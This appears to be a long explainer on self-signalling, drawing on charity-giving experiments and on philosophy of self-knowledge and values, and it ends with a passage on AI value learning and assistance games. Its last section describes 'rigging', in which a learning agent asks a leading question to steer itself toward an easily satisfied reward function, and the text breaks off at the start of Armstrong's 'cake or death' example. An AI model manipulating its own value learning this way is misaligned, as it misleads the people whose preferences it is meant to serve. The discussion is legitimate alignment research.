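| Type | Share of people | Cost of giving, minus the satisfaction of helping | Value of being sure of her type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 20% | $0 | $10 |
| Reluctant | 60% | $7 | $8 |
| Selfish | 20% | $20 | $0 |

Ana briefly understands her type when the letter arrives, but later remembers only what she did and what she learned about the charity. There is an 80% chance that the charity does good work, and nobody wants to give to it if it doesn't.

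First suppose that everyone learns that the charity does good work. Committed and reluctant people give, and selfish people refuse. A gift leaves the giver with a self-image worth

$$\frac{0.2\times\$10+0.6\times\$8}{0.8}=\$8.50$$

while refusing proves that she is selfish and leaves her with nothing. A reluctant Ana gives because $8.50 − $7 = $1.50 is better than zero.

Now suppose that people don't know whether the charity is any good but can look up a free rating. Committed people check and give if the rating is good. Everyone else throws the letter away, which leaves them with a self-image worth

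$$\frac{0.6\times\$8+0.2\times\$0}{0.8}=\$6$$

A reluctant Ana does best by not checking the rating. If she checked, she would later believe she was a committed person, which would be worth $10 to her. But she would have an 80% chance of having to pay the $7 cost of giving, an average of $5.60, leaving her with $4.40. If she checked and then refused to support a good charity, she would conclude that she was selfish.

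The share of people who give to a good charity therefore falls from 80% to 20%. You can't tell that someone is selfish from their staying ignorant, because three quarters of the people who stay ignorant would have given if they had known the charity was good. If Ana is selfish, she can still hope that she is one of the people who would have given.

The excuse depends on how people interpret ignorance. If everyone treated a failure to check as proof of selfishness, Ana would see herself as selfish if she threw the letter away, so even a selfish Ana would check and hope for a bad rating. This could explain why small changes in an experiment's design matter so much. According to Bénabou and Henkel, Zachary Grossman found that people avoided information much less when they had to actively choose whether to know, and almost never when they had to click to stay ignorant. But Exley and Kessler found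 that an active choice also reduced avoidance when people had no image to protect, so Grossman's result doesn't show that people were making excuses.

Two experiments by Grossman and van der Weele are better evidence that people signal to themselves. In one, many people didn't look up how their choice would affect the other person before making it, but did afterward. Laziness or a lack of interest would have kept them from looking at either time. In the other, some people paid to stay ignorant of the effect.

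However, most people won't pay much to stay ignorant. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, participants could open an envelope that had an even chance of containing a $10 donation. They then chose between donating its contents and taking money for themselves, usually about $2.50. When opening the envelope was free, slightly less than half left it closed. That fell to about 30% when leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and rose to about 70% when opening it cost 10 cents. Since such small sums changed so many decisions, many participants can't have cared much about staying ignorant.

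### Avoiding the request

People can also avoid a revealing choice. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber in which people could either divide a sum of money with someone else or leave with a smaller sum, in which case the other person got nothing. A significant number left, although staying was the better option both for a selfish person, who could keep everything, and for an altruistic one, who could share. When people had to play, most gave something. Those who left seem to have known that they would feel compelled to share and preferred to avoid the situation.

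A field experiment by Maja Adena and Steffen Huck tested a milder way of avoiding a request. Opera customers booking online saw an appeal for disadvantaged schoolchildren. In one version, those who didn't donate had to tick either "I have donated already" or "No, thank you", while in the other they could continue without ticking a box. Donations were significantly lower in the second version. In both versions the opera house knew who had donated, so concern for its opinion can't easily explain the difference. Refusing explicitly may have felt worse or been harder to forget. The boxes could also have made customers notice an appeal they would otherwise have skipped.

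### Discounts, prices and paid statements

Self-signalling also predicts that a payment can make a good deed less attractive. In a 2006 article, Bénabou and Tirole explained that people differ in how much they want money and how much they care about others. When someone does a good deed for nothing, the most likely reason is that she cares. If she is paid, she may have done it for the money, so the deed is weaker evidence of her values. Losing some of that evidence can outweigh the payment and lead some people to stop.

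Suppose a shop sells a product and sends part of the price to charity. At full price, 30 altruistic people and 10 others buy it, so a buyer has a 75% chance of being altruistic. A $1 discount then attracts 20 bargain hunters, which reduces that chance to 50%. If Ana values being sure of her altruism at $10, the discount saves her $1 but makes the boost to her self-image from buying worth $2.50 less. If more than 20 of the altruistic customers stop buying for this reason, the discount will reduce sales.

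In *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, Dubé, Luo and Fang tested this with two large field experiments that varied both the price of a product and the donation that came with it. When the donation was relatively large, a better offer did not always attract more buyers. Customers also reported feeling significantly less good about themselves when a large donation came with a large discount, which fits the idea that a discount makes the purchase weaker evidence of altruism. Dubé and colleagues found that other theories of why rewards backfire could not explain the rises and falls in demand. The customers' reports are useful because most experiments infer a concern with self-image from choices alone.

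Letting customers choose the price can have a similar effect. Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues found in field experiments published in 2012 that fewer people bought a product when they could pay what they wanted than when it had a low fixed price. Someone who cared only about money should like choosing the price at least as much, since she could pay the same amount or less. But if Ana chooses to pay $5 for something she thinks is worth $15, she may feel cheap and walk away, whereas she learns nothing about her generosity by paying a fixed price of $5. She might also walk away because she is embarrassed in front of the seller or doesn't know what amount would be appropriate.

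In another experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to tick a box expressing gratitude to the United States government. Between a quarter and a third refused, even though their answers were anonymous. Fewer refused when they expected others to see their answers, so the men were not refusing just to impress the people around them.

These men gave up money to avoid making a private statement that conflicted with their identity, as self-signalling predicts. But a man who was certain of his political views might also refuse, because he dislikes saying things he doesn't believe. To show that the men were signalling to themselves, an experimenter would need evidence that they were unsure of their views, or that ticking the box would have changed their opinions of themselves.

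### Effects that failed to appear

If people give partly to have good evidence about themselves later, they should give more when they know something will remind them of their choice. Joël van der Weele and Ferdinand von Siemens tested this by using a bracelet as a reminder of how people had divided money with a charity. The reminder did not change how much they gave.

This result is evidence against the explanation that people signal to their future selves. But participants may have expected to remember their choice anyway, or may not have cared what one small decision would show about them. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's account, people judge their actions as they perform them, so a later reminder need not matter.

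Regner and Matthey's experiment with uncertain returns also gave the theory little support, since more people used the uncertainty as an excuse than as an easy way to improve their self-image. Bodner's experiments with pledges had suggested the opposite, but Regner and Matthey's result fits the wiggle-room experiments, in which people exploit doubt about the consequences.

Grossman and Hua cite studies that found no information avoidance among Norwegians, in donation decisions, or in situations that depended on trust. They also report that small changes in a question's wording have had outsized effects in pilot studies. Cues meant to increase empathy had no effect, though they might have been expected to make people seek the information.

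Even an audience does not always make people more prosocial. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *How (not) to elicit social image effects*, tested whether people behave more prosocially when other participants can see their choices. In an experiment with 1,252 people, they behaved slightly less prosocially when others could see their choices, though the difference could have been due to chance. A second experiment with 750 people gave similar results.

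These experiments tested social image, so they don't show that people are indifferent to what they think of themselves. But they make it harder to measure self-image by comparing public choices with private ones. If people give the same amount in public and in private, they might be acting on a self-image that matters to them even when nobody is watching, but they might also be altruistic or find the task too trivial to care how they look. The results contrast with the licensing studies in which being watched seemed to matter most.

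### Selective memory and taboos

Someone who has acted selfishly can still think well of herself by forgetting it. In an experiment by Ryan Carlson and colleagues, people remembered giving more than they had, but only when they had made the decision themselves. Bénabou and Henkel also cite work by Charlotte Saucet and Marie Claire Villeval as evidence that people remember their moral choices better than their selfish ones. Ordinary forgetting should affect both equally.

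Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Maximilian Müller and colleagues of people who had said ten years earlier how many children they wanted. Those who went on to have more were willing to pay not to be reminded of their answer. The reminder could not change the size of their families, but it could make them doubt that they had wanted all their children.

Selective memory supports the claim that people care about their self-image, but it also makes self-signalling less necessary. If Ana expects to forget a refusal, she has less reason to give just to avoid seeing herself as selfish. And if she knows how selective her memory is, she should discount the good deeds she remembers. People don't seem to do this fully, since Bénabou and Henkel report that those with self-serving memories also end up with higher opinions of themselves.

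Merely thinking about some options can be bad news about one's own values. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain *mental taboos*, such as a refusal to consider what it would take to betray a friend or sell something sacred. Suppose a stranger offers Ana money for a friend's secret. If she is loyal, she will refuse any realistic offer, so she has little reason to ask how much it is. Suppose also that 10% of loyal people would ask out of curiosity, while 60% of disloyal people would ask because they might accept. Disloyal people are then six times as likely to ask. If Ana initially thought there was a 50% chance that she was loyal, asking would lower that to 14%, even if she then turned the money down.

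Looking up the charity's rating suggests that Ana is generous, because generous people have more use for it. A selfish person avoids the rating for fear of having to act on what she learns. By contrast, asking about the stranger's price suggests that Ana is disloyal, because disloyal people have more use for it, so someone who wants to see herself as loyal refuses to ask. Both people give up information that might have helped them decide.

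### Whether the self is the real audience

People may behave as if others can see their choices even when nobody can. Wolff (2025) argues in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind* that the self-image people want is best understood as the reputation they want. In his view, people in laboratories seem to signal to themselves because their minds are well adapted to the social incentives of everyday life, and they behave the same way in unfamiliar, contrived situations.

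If Wolff is right, Ana gives in private out of habit, because she has spent her life among people who notice generosity, and she throws away the charity's letter because "I didn't know" is usually a good excuse. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber in which ignorance partly protected selfish people from others' blame. Such a habit would also explain why the bracelet had no effect, since a private reminder doesn't change what anyone else will think.

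Wolff's argument resembles Adam Smith's claim that a person who grew up alone could not think about his own character. But Smith's spectator eventually judges without anyone else present. Ana's concern for her self-image could likewise have begun as a concern for her reputation and still lead her to infer her values from what she does.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying something only Ana knows. Suppose she makes the same anonymous gift in two cases, but in one she knows that a computer would have made it for her anyway. If she gives out of a habit of impressing others, this knowledge should matter little, because an imagined onlooker would see the same gift. If she is signalling to herself, she should value the gift less when it would have happened anyway.

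## Finding out what one values and deciding what to value

So far Ana has treated her gifts as evidence about her values. But she also decides whether to make them, and it seems odd that she could learn about herself from evidence she produced on purpose. The worry can be put as an argument:

1. My actions are evidence of what I value.
2. When I deliberate, I choose my action.
3. So I choose the evidence.
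4. Evidence that someone chooses for its message supports that message less.
5. So the more I act with my self-image in view, the less I can learn from my record.

If this is right, Ana can't find out whether she is generous by trying hard to be generous.

### Testing the argument

Ana's gifts are evidence of altruism only if a selfish person in her position would have been less likely to make them. In *Knowing Yourself*, a draft chapter of *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes Woody, who spends much of his time at work filing and labelling documents. Woody may do it because he is fastidious or because he is afraid of his boss, and the filing looks the same either way. Actions can therefore be very weak evidence of values.

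Ana chooses each gift when she deliberates, but she never chooses her ten-year record as a whole. The record results from many separate decisions, some of which she makes without much thought, and whatever she cares about can influence every one.

Choosing the evidence also doesn't let her control what it shows. A student chooses every answer in a mathematics exam, knowing that an examiner will judge her by them. Her answers are still good evidence of what she knows, because she can't reliably choose the right ones unless she knows the mathematics. If the examiner only asked her to tick a box saying that she knew it, her tick would be almost no evidence that she did.

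Whether a gift is more like the exam or the tick depends on who finds it easy to give. Suppose again that altruistic people give to 80% of appeals and selfish people to 40% when they aren't thinking about their self-image. A wish to think well of themselves then turns a share $a$ of the altruistic people's refusals into gifts, and a share $s$ of the selfish people's. The likelihood ratio of a gift becomes

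$$\frac{P(\text{gift}\mid\text{altruistic})}{P(\text{gift}\mid\text{selfish})}=\frac{0.8+0.2a}{0.4+0.6s}$$

If the wish turns half of each type's refusals into gifts, it works like the pressure from Ana's boss. The argument is then right that a gift becomes weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2, but it is wrong about refusals, which are as informative as before.

The answer changes if selfish people find it harder to give than altruistic people do. Suppose concern for self-image turns 90% of altruistic people's refusals into gifts but only 10% of selfish people's. Altruistic people now give 98% of the time and selfish people 46%, so the ratio of their giving rates rises slightly, from 2 to 2.1. A refusal becomes much stronger evidence of selfishness, because selfish people now refuse 27 times as often as altruistic people. With the same starting rates of 80% and 40%, concern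 for self-image makes a gift more informative whenever $a$ is more than six times $s$. In the earlier example of the $35 gift, only an altruistic Ana would pay that much for a good opinion of herself, so the gift was convincing even though she chose it to show herself that she was altruistic.

The conclusion therefore holds for gestures that a selfish person can make almost as easily as an altruistic person, but it does not always hold for real sacrifices.

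The cost of a gift only partly shows what the giver values, because people also differ in how much they want a good self-image. If Ana were selfish but badly wanted to be altruistic, she might give as much as she would if she were altruistic and hardly thought about her self-image. She couldn't tell from a large gift alone whether she cares about strangers or wants to be someone who does.

But perhaps wanting to care about something is a way of valuing it. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and Cassam uses this proposal to explain what it is to have socialist values. By that definition, if Ana wishes she wanted to help strangers, she already values helping them, and a gift she makes because of that wish is real evidence that she does. The definition seems too broad, though, because it also covers someone who wants the desire only because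 it would reflect well on her.

### Looking at the charity instead of oneself

The argument also assumes that Ana needs her record. People can usually say what they think without consulting evidence about themselves, and others take their word for it. Philosophers call this *first-person authority*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists several reasons for thinking self-knowledge special. For instance, it might be unusually secure, come from a method that works only on one's own mind, or depend on the active part people play in forming their own attitudes.

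Gareth Evans described one such method in 1982. If someone asks Ana whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers governments and armies, not herself. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran uses Roy Edgley's word for this and calls the question about her belief *transparent* to the question about the world. Ana answers both questions by considering the same reasons, but the questions are still different, since she could be right that she expects a war and wrong that one will happen.

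Moran explains transparency by distinguishing two ways of asking about one's own mind. A person answers a *theoretical* question by discovering a fact that already exists, and a *deliberative* question by making up her mind. "I don't know how I feel about that" can mean that she can't identify her feeling, or that she hasn't settled how to feel. When Ana asks herself, as a deliberative question, whether she wants to help the people in the appeal, she thinks about their situation and what her money could do. If that settles what she wants, she knows the answer without looking at her receipts.

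*The Puzzle of Transparency* asks how a fact about the world could tell Ana anything about her own mind. According to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, philosophers such as Alex Byrne and Jordi Fernández look for an empirical justification. One possibility is that Ana infers "I believe there will be a war" from "There will be a war". That inference is poor logic in general, but *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Moran's book, points out that it is safe for anyone who has just concluded that there will be a war, because she then believes it. For Moran, Ana commits herself to an answer rather than inferring her belief, and her authority comes from that commitment.

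The MIT OpenCourseWare notes also object that people often report a settled belief without deciding anything. Someone who has lived in Cambridge for years doesn't reconsider the evidence when asked whether she believes she lives there. If her answer still has first-person authority, such authority can't always come from making up one's mind afresh.

Desires are harder to fit into the theory. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus asks how a hungry diner can learn what he wants by looking at a menu. The dishes are out in the world, but he seems to be waiting for one of them to appeal to him. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's deliberative model can apply to desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. By contrast, Byrne argues in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* that the transparent account can and must extend to mental states in general.

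Ana's case supports the doubters. She can conclude that the charity deserves her money and still find that she doesn't much care whether it gets any. Moran allows for this, because he treats agreement between people's desires and their judgments about what is worth wanting as an ideal of rationality that they can fail to meet.

#### The gambler's resolution

In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, an extract from *Being and Nothingness*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely decided to stop. When he comes near the gaming table, he turns to his resolution for help and finds only a memory. He has to feel again the force of the reasons that seemed to forbid him to play yesterday, the threat of ruin and the thought of disappointing his family, and decide again, because his earlier decision cannot stop him from playing.

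Moran uses the gambler's case to contrast a prediction with a commitment. The gambler can treat his resolution as a psychological fact and estimate from his history how likely he is to keep it, or he can treat it as a decision he is responsible for carrying out. He can't replace the commitment with the prediction, because the prediction's reliability depends on how firm the commitment is. If he needs statistics to feel sure that he won't play, he is already wavering, which makes his resolution weaker evidence that he won't.

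Suppose Ana has decided to donate to a charity this month and has followed through on six of her last ten such decisions. A friend can reasonably put the chance that she will give at 60%. But if the charity asks whether she will give and Ana replies "probably", she sounds as if she hasn't decided. Moran would say she was evading responsibility if she told the charity it could work out the odds as well as she could. She would also be evading responsibility if she promised to give and dismissed her four failures as irrelevant.

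Making a prediction of this kind can help make it true. Moran describes someone who expects to backslide eventually and so decides to do it now, in a controlled way. Her lapse confirms her expectation, and after several lapses she trusts her predictions more than her decisions. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, fear of setting a precedent can keep a weak-willed Ana at the food bank. That works only while she has a reputation with herself to protect, which Moran's backslider has lost.

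People should still use what they know about themselves when they make decisions. A gambler who knows his history would be wise to ask the casino to ban him, and Ana would be wise to set up a standing order. Each would be using a prediction to help carry out a commitment. But Ana's record can't give her a reason to think that the charity deserves her money.

Self-signalling mixes the two attitudes oddly. Ana decides to give, then looks at the gift as though she had come across it. Moran thinks deliberation has failed when it ends in a state of mind that people treat as evidence of what they believe or intend, rather than in a settled belief or intention. Someone who gives to find out whether she cares seems to make a similar mistake, unless she has good reason to doubt that deliberating could settle the question.

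### Knowing oneself by interpretation

Other philosophers think people have good reason to doubt it. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's, but with more evidence. Peter Carruthers argued in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people have no direct access to their beliefs and decisions, and instead infer them from their behaviour, circumstances, inner speech and mental images, using the same ability that lets them understand others. The choice-blindness experiments fit this view, because participants were as confident when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their real ones.

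Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) gives a detailed example of how this might work for desires. A young mother called Katherine is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She isn't sure whether they express a wish, a question or something else. Over the following months, she catches herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn, and she feels something like envy when an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant. Then she notices that she always imagines a child exactly like her son, so perhaps she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child.

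If Katherine asks whether she has good reasons to want another child, she is asking what to want. She also has to find out what she already wants, which she does by looking for the most likely cause of her thoughts and feelings. Lawlor calls this *causal self-interpretation*. One sign that Katherine has found the right answer is that it explains why the same images keep coming back. Another is that once she accepts it, she stops asking whether she wants another child and starts imagining how to arrange it.

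Neither sign is conclusive. Lawlor points out that some people find not knowing what they want so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. They may feel settled only because they have stopped asking. If they then treat the way they live as evidence that the answer was right, they count the same evidence twice, as Ana did when she gave because she thought she was generous.

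Katherine also acts partly to learn about herself. While still unsure, she puts off donating her son's old baby clothes to see how it feels to be someone who wants another child. This doesn't weaken her evidence in the way the five-step argument predicts, because she isn't trying to get a particular answer. In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, Cassam gives the simpler example of someone who orders champagne and immediately realises that he wanted a vodka martini. Ana could try the same thing by writing a cheque and noticing whether she hopes for an excuse not to post it.

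#### Trivial and substantial self-knowledge

Cassam thinks philosophers have been misled by easy examples, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. He calls this *trivial* self-knowledge and distinguishes it, as a matter of degree, from *substantial* self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. Substantial self-knowledge takes more effort, leaves more room for error, and is harder to separate from how a person likes to see herself. He notes that Carruthers's book, which is about knowledge of current thoughts, explicitly leaves out character and abilities.

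Transparency doesn't settle Ana's question, partly because the question is a substantial one. By thinking about the charity, she can find out that she believes it does good work. She can also decide how much to give. But her decision may not bring into line with it the weight she gives to strangers' welfare when she is tired, or when nobody has asked her to think about it.

Ana can learn about her values from her feelings as well as her receipts. Cassam borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor of a man who feels moral solidarity only with people of his own race. Even if he behaved faultlessly, he would learn something important about his values by noticing how he feels. Ana might learn more from her reaction to someone else's gift than from any gift of her own. She would be pleased that another donor had solved the problem first if she cared about the people, but perhaps a little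 disappointed if she had mainly wanted to be the one who helped.

Moran's main objection to such accounts is that people who know their attitudes only from evidence are estranged from them. A patient in therapy might accept, on excellent evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she thinks about what that person did, she may not believe that they betrayed her, so she can report her attitude accurately but can't endorse it.

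This shows that interpretation can leave something out, but it needn't. Katherine might infer that she wants a child and then embrace the desire wholeheartedly. Moran also argues, more generally, that nobody can treat all her thoughts as mere evidence. If Ana regarded each conclusion about herself as more evidence to interpret, she would never reach a view about anything. Cassam can accept this, because he doesn't claim that people must infer their passing thoughts and feelings before using them as evidence.

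### Whether there is a fact to find

Interpreting her past actions makes most sense if Ana already has values to uncover. Suppose she has given every year for ten years. She made the first two gifts because she was in a cheerful mood. She made the later ones because she thought of herself as generous, and repetition made giving easier. She now looks forward to the appeal. What she can conclude about herself depends partly on what values are.

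#### Values as hidden facts

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people reason about their values as they do about other hidden facts, treating feelings of reward as evidence. In their example, someone enjoys a dish and then feels disgusted to learn that it contains ant larvae. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects, so he no longer takes it as good evidence that he doesn't value the dish. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

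Ana can do the same with the warm feeling she gets from giving. Suppose she would have it if she valued strangers' welfare or liked being thanked, but not otherwise. She gives each explanation a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. Having the feeling raises the probability she gives to valuing strangers' welfare to two thirds. If she then learns that she likes being thanked, that probability drops back to 0.5, even if she has had the feeling for ten years, because she would have had it anyway.

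Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover, not that such values exist. Wentworth compares them to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. A viewer can learn about the apple even though it exists only on the screen. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer will conclude that the television is faulty, but if the apple slowly changes shape, he will conclude that the apple has changed. Ana's cheerful moods are like the blue screen, and her ten years of growing concern for strangers are more like the changing apple. On this view, her reinforced values can be as real as any she had before.

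Nobody has a rule for telling a fault in the evidence about someone's values from a change in the values themselves. Giving may have become pleasant to Ana through habit alone. One person could say that the habit was interfering with the evidence, and another that it had given her a new value, even if they agreed about everything she had felt. Wentworth replies that a hidden quantity can be useful even when all the possible evidence leaves it slightly uncertain, as with the temperature of a gas inferred from the speeds of its particles. But with enough particles that uncertainty is tiny, while the two people disagree about whether Ana is altruistic at all.

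#### Values made by commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can create some of their reasons by committing themselves. She focuses on options that are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. Suppose Ana can't decide between supporting disaster relief abroad and a youth club on her own street. The offer of a free tote bag from one of them doesn't settle the matter, as it would if they were exactly equal. Chang thinks Ana can then commit to one of the causes, and that this gives her a new reason to support it.

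If Ana decided ten years ago which cause to value more, there may have been no earlier fact about which mattered more to her for her gifts to reveal. Her gifts carried out her commitment. Her values are her own because she endorsed them, even if habit later helped her keep giving. But if she let the payments continue because cancelling them was a nuisance, she wasn't acting on a commitment.

This makes commitments seem fragile. If Ana can give herself a reason by deciding, she can presumably remove it by changing her mind. Like Sartre's gambler, she would find every month that nothing held her except her willingness to decide again. Chang limits the power to create reasons by deciding to cases where a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so Ana couldn't make cruelty worthwhile just by committing to it. Ana may also struggle to tell whether she committed herself or drifted, because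 she may have forgotten and her receipts would look the same in both cases.

#### Values one grows into

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. A student may take a music appreciation class because she suspects she is missing something. She can't yet say what is good about a symphony, and she may need other motives, such as a grade or a small treat, to stay awake until the end. If the class succeeds, she will later understand her reason for taking it, which she was only dimly aware of when she enrolled.

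Ana may have given in the second year because she hoped to become someone who cared about strangers. If so, that gift is poor evidence that she already cared, but it helped her learn to care, and concern for her self-image was one of the motives that kept her practising. Her values would then be her own because she had worked to acquire them.

An aspiring person knows that she doesn't yet fully have the value she aspires to. The Ana who gave because she thought she was already generous wasn't aspiring, even if she made the same gifts and now cares just as much. Callard's account therefore distinguishes between two people whose past actions and present values could be identical.

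The hardest problem for this account is that corruption can feel like growth. Someone who has gradually joined a cult may also say that she struggled at first and now sees what matters. To tell her apart from the music student, Callard needs a standard of what is worth valuing that doesn't depend on how convinced a person ends up, and Ana can't find that standard in her own history.

#### Choices that change the chooser

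L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change what a person cares about and give her knowledge she couldn't have had beforehand. Paul's examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't imagine what it will be like, and can't reliably predict from her present preferences whether she will enjoy it. Paul suggests that the person can still choose by asking herself whether she wants to discover who she would become.

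Ten years of giving might be transformative, even though a single $10 gift isn't. If those years changed Ana, her present satisfaction isn't good evidence that she cared about strangers at the start, or even that she chose well. If she had refused every appeal, she might now be equally satisfied with looking after herself. Her values would be her own in both lives, and neither version of her would be the real one.

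Critics reply that people know more about unfamiliar experiences than Paul allows. Someone who has enjoyed red and green grapes can reasonably expect to enjoy a yellow one, and Ana could have asked people who had been giving for years. Their answers would have helped her predict whether she would be content, but would have helped less in deciding whether to become like them, because giving might already have changed them.

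#### Whether a habit makes a value less one's own

Ana's generosity isn't less her own just because it began by accident. People don't choose most of what shapes their values, including their parents and the place where they grew up. It seems to matter more whether she now cares about the people the charity helps or only about continuing to give.

Moran's account of fear suggests a way to tell whether repeated giving has left Ana with a real concern for the people the charity helps or only a routine. People can be afraid of something they know is harmless, but they still have to accept that it matters whether there is anything to fear. In the same way, if Ana values the charity's work, it should matter to her whether the work does any good. Suppose she learns that the charity has been wasting its money. She has a real concern if she looks for another way to help the same people, and a routine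 if she keeps paying because giving to this charity is simply what she does. Her ten years of identical gifts can't show which she has, because until now either would have led her to give.

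## Artificial agents that learn what to value

Suppose Ana lets an artificial assistant manage her charitable giving on a monthly budget. The assistant has ten years of her receipts, but it hasn't been told whether she cares more about disaster relief abroad or the youth club on her street. A programmer could write a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes and so defines the assistant's goal. If the programmer guessed wrong, the assistant would pursue the wrong goal. In *value learning*, the assistant instead assigns a probability to each reward function that might be correct and updates these probabilities on evidence, usually what people do.

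To interpret Ana's choices, the assistant needs a theory of how people act on their values. A common one is that they tend to choose what they value more, but not always:

$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a';\theta)}}$$

$\theta$ stands for Ana's values, $Q(a;\theta)$ for how good action $a$ is by those values, and $\beta$ for how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose the cause she prefers is worth one unit more to her than the other, and $\beta$ is 1. She chooses the club 73% of the time if she prefers it and 27% of the time if she doesn't. One gift to the club therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and raises the assistant's probability that she prefers the club from 0.5 to 0.73. If $\beta$ were zero, she would choose at random and the assistant would learn nothing from her gift.

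### Assistance games

Computer scientists have worked on *inverse reinforcement learning*, or inferring reward functions from behaviour, since around 2000. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a flaw in using it to give machines the right values. A robot that simply adopted the values it inferred would watch someone make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee itself. They instead gave the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's actual reward function, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Researchers now usually call this set-up an *assistance game*.

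The other flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people behave as if nobody were learning from them. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this and had no other information would conclude only that she preferred paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth slightly less, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Like Ana when she signals to herself, she chooses her action partly for what it will show, but here the robot is the one learning from it.

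For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then plans using those predictions. Working with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant often removed the other excess blocks.

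Laidlaw and colleagues only proposed using assistance games to train language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to existing models without further training. The assistant lists possible meanings of a request, weights them, and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.

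An assistant can still be hard to correct if it takes behaviour too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's best next move for the shape she wants is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing it at the side or on top would be equally good. Her move therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, because someone who wanted the other shape would have made it half the time. If the robot starts with a probability $b$ that she wants the first shape, its posterior is

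$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is below one third, the posterior stays below one half, and the robot will build the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to be teaching it avoids this mistake, because it infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top to make that clear.

Changing values are harder to accommodate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that repeat many times. In the long run, the person and the assistant earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and under a standard assumption in computer science no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before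 the game starts. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as Ana's would if each gift made her more inclined to give again.

### Steering the answer

A learner that acts while it is still learning can affect its own evidence. Suppose an agent considers two reward functions, A and B, equally likely to be the correct one. If A is correct, pursuing A scores 10, and if B is correct, pursuing B scores 2. Pursuing the wrong one scores 0. The agent can run a test that reveals which is correct, or ask a leading question that always returns the answer "A". It then adopts whatever answer it gets.

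| What the agent does | Average score by the reward function it ends up with | Average score by the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the honest test | 6 | 6 |
| Asks the leading question | 10 | 5 |

The honest test leads to a score of 10 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 6. After the leading question, the agent always pursues A, which is correct only half the time, so it averages 5, the same as if it had pursued A without asking anything. But if the agent judges its plans by the reward function it will end up with, it prefers the leading question and would sacrifice up to 4 points to ask it.

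This is *rigging*, the steering of a learning process toward a reward function that is easy to satisfy. An agent that used Bayes' rule to infer which function was correct would have no incentive to do this. It would know that the leading question returns "A" in either case, so the answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave each function's probability at one half. The incentive arises when the answer itself determines what the agent should pursue, regardless of how the agent obtained it. Designers have a reason to build agents that way because they want people to be able to tell the agent what to do.

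#### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The agent initially considers each equally likely to be right. It can ask its programmers, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people.

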